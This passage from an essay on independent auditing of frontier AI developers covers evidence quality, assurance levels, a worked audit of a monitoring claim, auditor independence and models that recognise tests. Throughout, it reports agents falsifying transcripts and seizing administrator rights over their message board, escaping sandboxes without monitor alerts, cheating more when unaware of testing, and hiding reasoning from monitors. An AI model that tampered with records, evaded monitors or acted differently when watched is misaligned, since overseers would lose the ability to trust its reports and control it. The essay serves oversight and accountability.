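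5. Management's word. An executive signs a statement that nothing escaped.

Which evidence is better depends on the claim. A test in September shows little about whether the sandbox had the same flaw in June, so the logs are better evidence of that. Hugging Face's records of the attack on it were better than OpenAI's in one respect, because OpenAI had no control over them.

Third-party evidence has to reach the auditor without passing through the company. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had relied for years on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the money supposedly held there.

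The rule about controls matters even more for AI than for accounts, because an AI agent may be able to alter the records of its own behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack with help from Redwood Research. The investigators estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and fairly obvious experiments. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the contents of the agents' message board, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

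### Four levels of AI audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed *frontier AI auditing*, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the co-authors work for groups that assess AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal, so the proposal, like a developer's statement, comes partly from people who stand to benefit. But Brundage and colleagues are open about what each kind of audit would miss.

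The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
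| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release rule this time" | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and processes; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | "There was no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
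| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | "The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged level 3 very difficult at the time of writing and level 4 infeasible.

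Most outside evaluators have much less access than even level 1 requires. According to the paper, they generally see what ordinary customers see, work under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately, and assess a model once. They seldom examine how the company makes decisions. Developers sometimes don't name the evaluators they used.

An accurate assessment of one system can also give a misleading picture of the whole company. An auditor may study a well-guarded public product while the developer's staff use a riskier experimental model, as OpenAI's did in July. A developer may change a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can carry them out in small steps as an agent. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to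 steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and its management.

### Testing one claim: "all internal test runs are monitored"

In this invented example, a developer makes that claim about the past three months. Its monitoring dashboard lists 40,000 test runs, each with a green tick.

The auditor first clarifies the terms in the developer's statement. "Monitored" could mean that software recorded the run, that another AI system reviewed it afterwards, or that someone could have stopped it. "Test runs" might exclude tests during training or tests by contractors. The auditor and the developer agree that a run counts as monitored if a monitor read the agent's actions and written reasoning from start to finish, and if any alert reached a person on duty within 15 minutes. OpenAI's July tests would not have counted as monitored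 under this definition because its reasoning monitors were off.

The dashboard can't show runs that the monitoring system missed, so the auditor gets a second list from the scheduler, the software that assigns computer chips to each job. This list contains 40,600 runs, 600 more than the dashboard shows. Of those 600, 450 crashed before the model did anything, but the other 150 ran to the end with no monitor. This shows the auditor, without reading any alerts, that the claim is false as worded.

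METR similarly checked its own evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI shared an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

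The scheduler belongs to the developer too, so the auditor asks the cloud company for its bills. These show a million hours of chip use, but the scheduler recorded only 980,000. If a typical test takes 20 hours of chip time, the missing 20,000 hours are enough for 1,000 unrecorded tests. Maintenance might also explain the gap, so the auditor asks for the maintenance records. This kind of accounting is hard to do well, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing use on trust.

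Next, the auditor opens the original logs for 300 of the 40,000 ticked runs, chosen at random. If all 300 meet the definition, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the ticked runs, or 400, fail to meet it. But if 40 of the runs had no working monitor, the sample would have only about a 26% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also check every run in the most dangerous group, such as the 400 cybersecurity tests with the model's safeguards switched off.

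A monitor can be running and still miss forbidden actions. To test for this, the auditor has agents make a harmless forbidden request in 50 runs, without telling the staff on duty. Alerts for 46 of the requests reach a person in time. This result applies only to agents that don't hide what they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested monitors that read agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

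The auditor then interviews the engineer who runs the tests, the person who answers alerts and their manager separately, so that they can't agree on an account. It is better to ask "When did the monitor last fail, and what did you do?" than "Are all runs monitored?", which is easy to answer with a yes. The auditor can compare the more specific answer with the logs. Interviews can also reveal what the documents leave out. METR's investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and several described message boards that predated the period under investigation.

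Exceptions to a developer's statement tend to cluster, so the auditor looks hardest at emergency restarts, new experimental models and tests built by outside partners. Anthropic found that four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests all occurred in evaluations from the same partner. It then scanned a large group of transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage of the scan. The scan found the four known incidents again, and no others as severe. Checking that a scan finds known cases is sensible, but four is a small number. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Where the law protects employees who report problems, a tip from one may reveal an exception that no scan was designed to find.

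The auditor asks for a management representation only at the end. It should say that the company has identified every computing cluster it uses for tests. The auditor's conclusion might read: "The claim is false because at least 150 of 40,150 completed runs had no monitor. All 400 high-risk cybersecurity runs and all 300 sampled runs had a monitor. Staff received alerts for 46 of 50 simple violations. We did not test whether the monitor detects agents that conceal their actions, and we could not account for 2% of computing use." A regulator could do much more with this conclusion than with the company's original, more flattering sentence.

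### What changes when the company doesn't choose its auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to have outside auditors measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

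The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, the researchers also assigned auditors to factories at random, so the auditors could not choose their clients. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and technical staff repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

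Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports to reach the regulator.

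These figures show how little a conflicted auditor can add. Suppose auditors never accused a clean factory. Of every 100 factories, all 41 clean ones and 52 of the 59 dirty ones would get a good report. A factory with a good report would then have a 44% chance of being clean, compared with 41% before the audit. If the 80% reduction applied equally to these readings, only about ten dirty factories would get a good report, and the chance would rise to 80%.

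The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment and the checking at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure twice than an AI company's safety practices. But the repeat measurements have a fairly direct equivalent in AI. A second team could redo a random tenth of an evaluator's tests and publish how often the results differed.

### Who pays and admits AI evaluators?

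The evaluators of frontier models work under very different terms, and none has the independence of the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Evaluator | Who decides on the work | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, with Redwood Research, on the July attack | OpenAI invited them and set the dates in scope | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | Six days on OpenAI's premises; about 1,300 transcripts | Their own report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
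| AISI | AISI chooses its tests; the developer chooses whether to allow them before release | British government | Varies by developer and model | Publishes its own research |
| CrowdStrike, a security company, on the July attack | OpenAI engaged it | A client relationship with OpenAI | Enough, OpenAI says, to validate key findings | OpenAI describes its role in OpenAI's own report |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* presents the work of CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as outside support for its investigation. But METR states that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope, and that its investigators did not see the report before publication. They also did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but it is no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

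METR was not paid a fee, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs developers to keep inviting it. It acknowledges in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The disclosure lets readers allow for this pressure. An investigator appointed by a regulator, with a legal right to the transcripts, would have much less reason to feel it.

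OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore tell roughly what kind of information is missing. METR now wants more than it had in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving several developers' agents, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

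Public funding doesn't guarantee access either. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few weeks earlier, AISI had published an account of 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. It had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, although it had put similar limits on Mythos 5 and still let AISI test it. AISI was again testing Anthropic's models before release by the time of Mythos 5.2. Still, an evaluator has reason to worry about how a company will receive its findings if the company can deny it access.

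Auditors' access also varies between companies. In a study of whether models sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. They could therefore examine Anthropic's models more closely, which matters when comparing the results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies from finance, including public registers of auditors' interests, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts. They also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Refusing would then hurt the company, just as silence hurts a seller whose buyers know it has something to disclose.

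### Secrets, scarce experts and changing models

Developers have legitimate secrets, and an auditor who sees model weights could leak them. Other industries let auditors inspect sensitive material in secure rooms, or share it only with a small team that isn't involved in competing business. These methods protect the company, but the public has to rely more on the auditor. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from agents' reasoning, while OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. Technical solutions are at an early stage. AISI and Anthropic have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

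Few people can do this work, and many of them own shares in the companies that need auditing. Financial auditors usually treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each, and there are not many more than six frontier developers.

The shortage also pushes auditors to use AI. METR's three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected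 one. Using another developer's model, at least to recheck a sample, would have reduced the risk of an undetected lie.

An audit can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and had replaced it twice by mid-November. A level 2 audit takes months, so one that began in June could easily have ended with findings about a model that had already been replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be to count as material. Audits of things that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a test, should stay valid longer.

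### When the model suspects a test

Every method that involves observing a model's behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. The older models that Souly and colleagues studied could not reliably tell AISI's tests from real use.

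The 96% may include cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested but carried on as before. Anthropic's figure of 43% counts only transcripts in which the awareness shaped a choice. As cheema notes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, so the important question is whether its behavior is consistent.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice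 calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task, but it measures the effect of awareness directly, and developers could do the same on a much larger scale.

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose that safe models always pass a test, and that the test exposes a dangerous model 80% of the time if the model suspects nothing, but only 10% of the time if it suspects a test. Before the test, an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe. A pass raises that estimate to 75% if dangerous models suspect a test in 20% of cases, but to only 53% if they suspect one in 96% of cases.

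A second evaluator would not help much. When a developer and an outside institute both report good behaviour, their results may not be independent support for each other if the model recognised both tests, because the same fault could explain both results. Making auditors more honest, more independent or better paid would not fix this. AISI found that earlier Anthropic models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research in its tests, but said it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

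Bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well misbehave without one. But a model may also do something harmful because it thinks the situation isn't real. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the test's developers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was connected to the open internet.

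Written reasoning has helped auditors tell these cases apart, but it is becoming less informative. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. In one of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An original log is excellent evidence of what a model wrote, but auditors cannot use it to see reasoning that the model did not write down.

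Auditors can build tests from real tasks, compare a model's behaviour with and without hints that it is being tested, and study records of ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. They can also give more weight to claims that do not depend on the model's behaviour. A cloud company's bill and a scheduler's list of jobs, for example, are the same whether or not the model suspects a test. An auditor may therefore be much more confident that a developer monitored all its test runs than that the model in those runs is safe.
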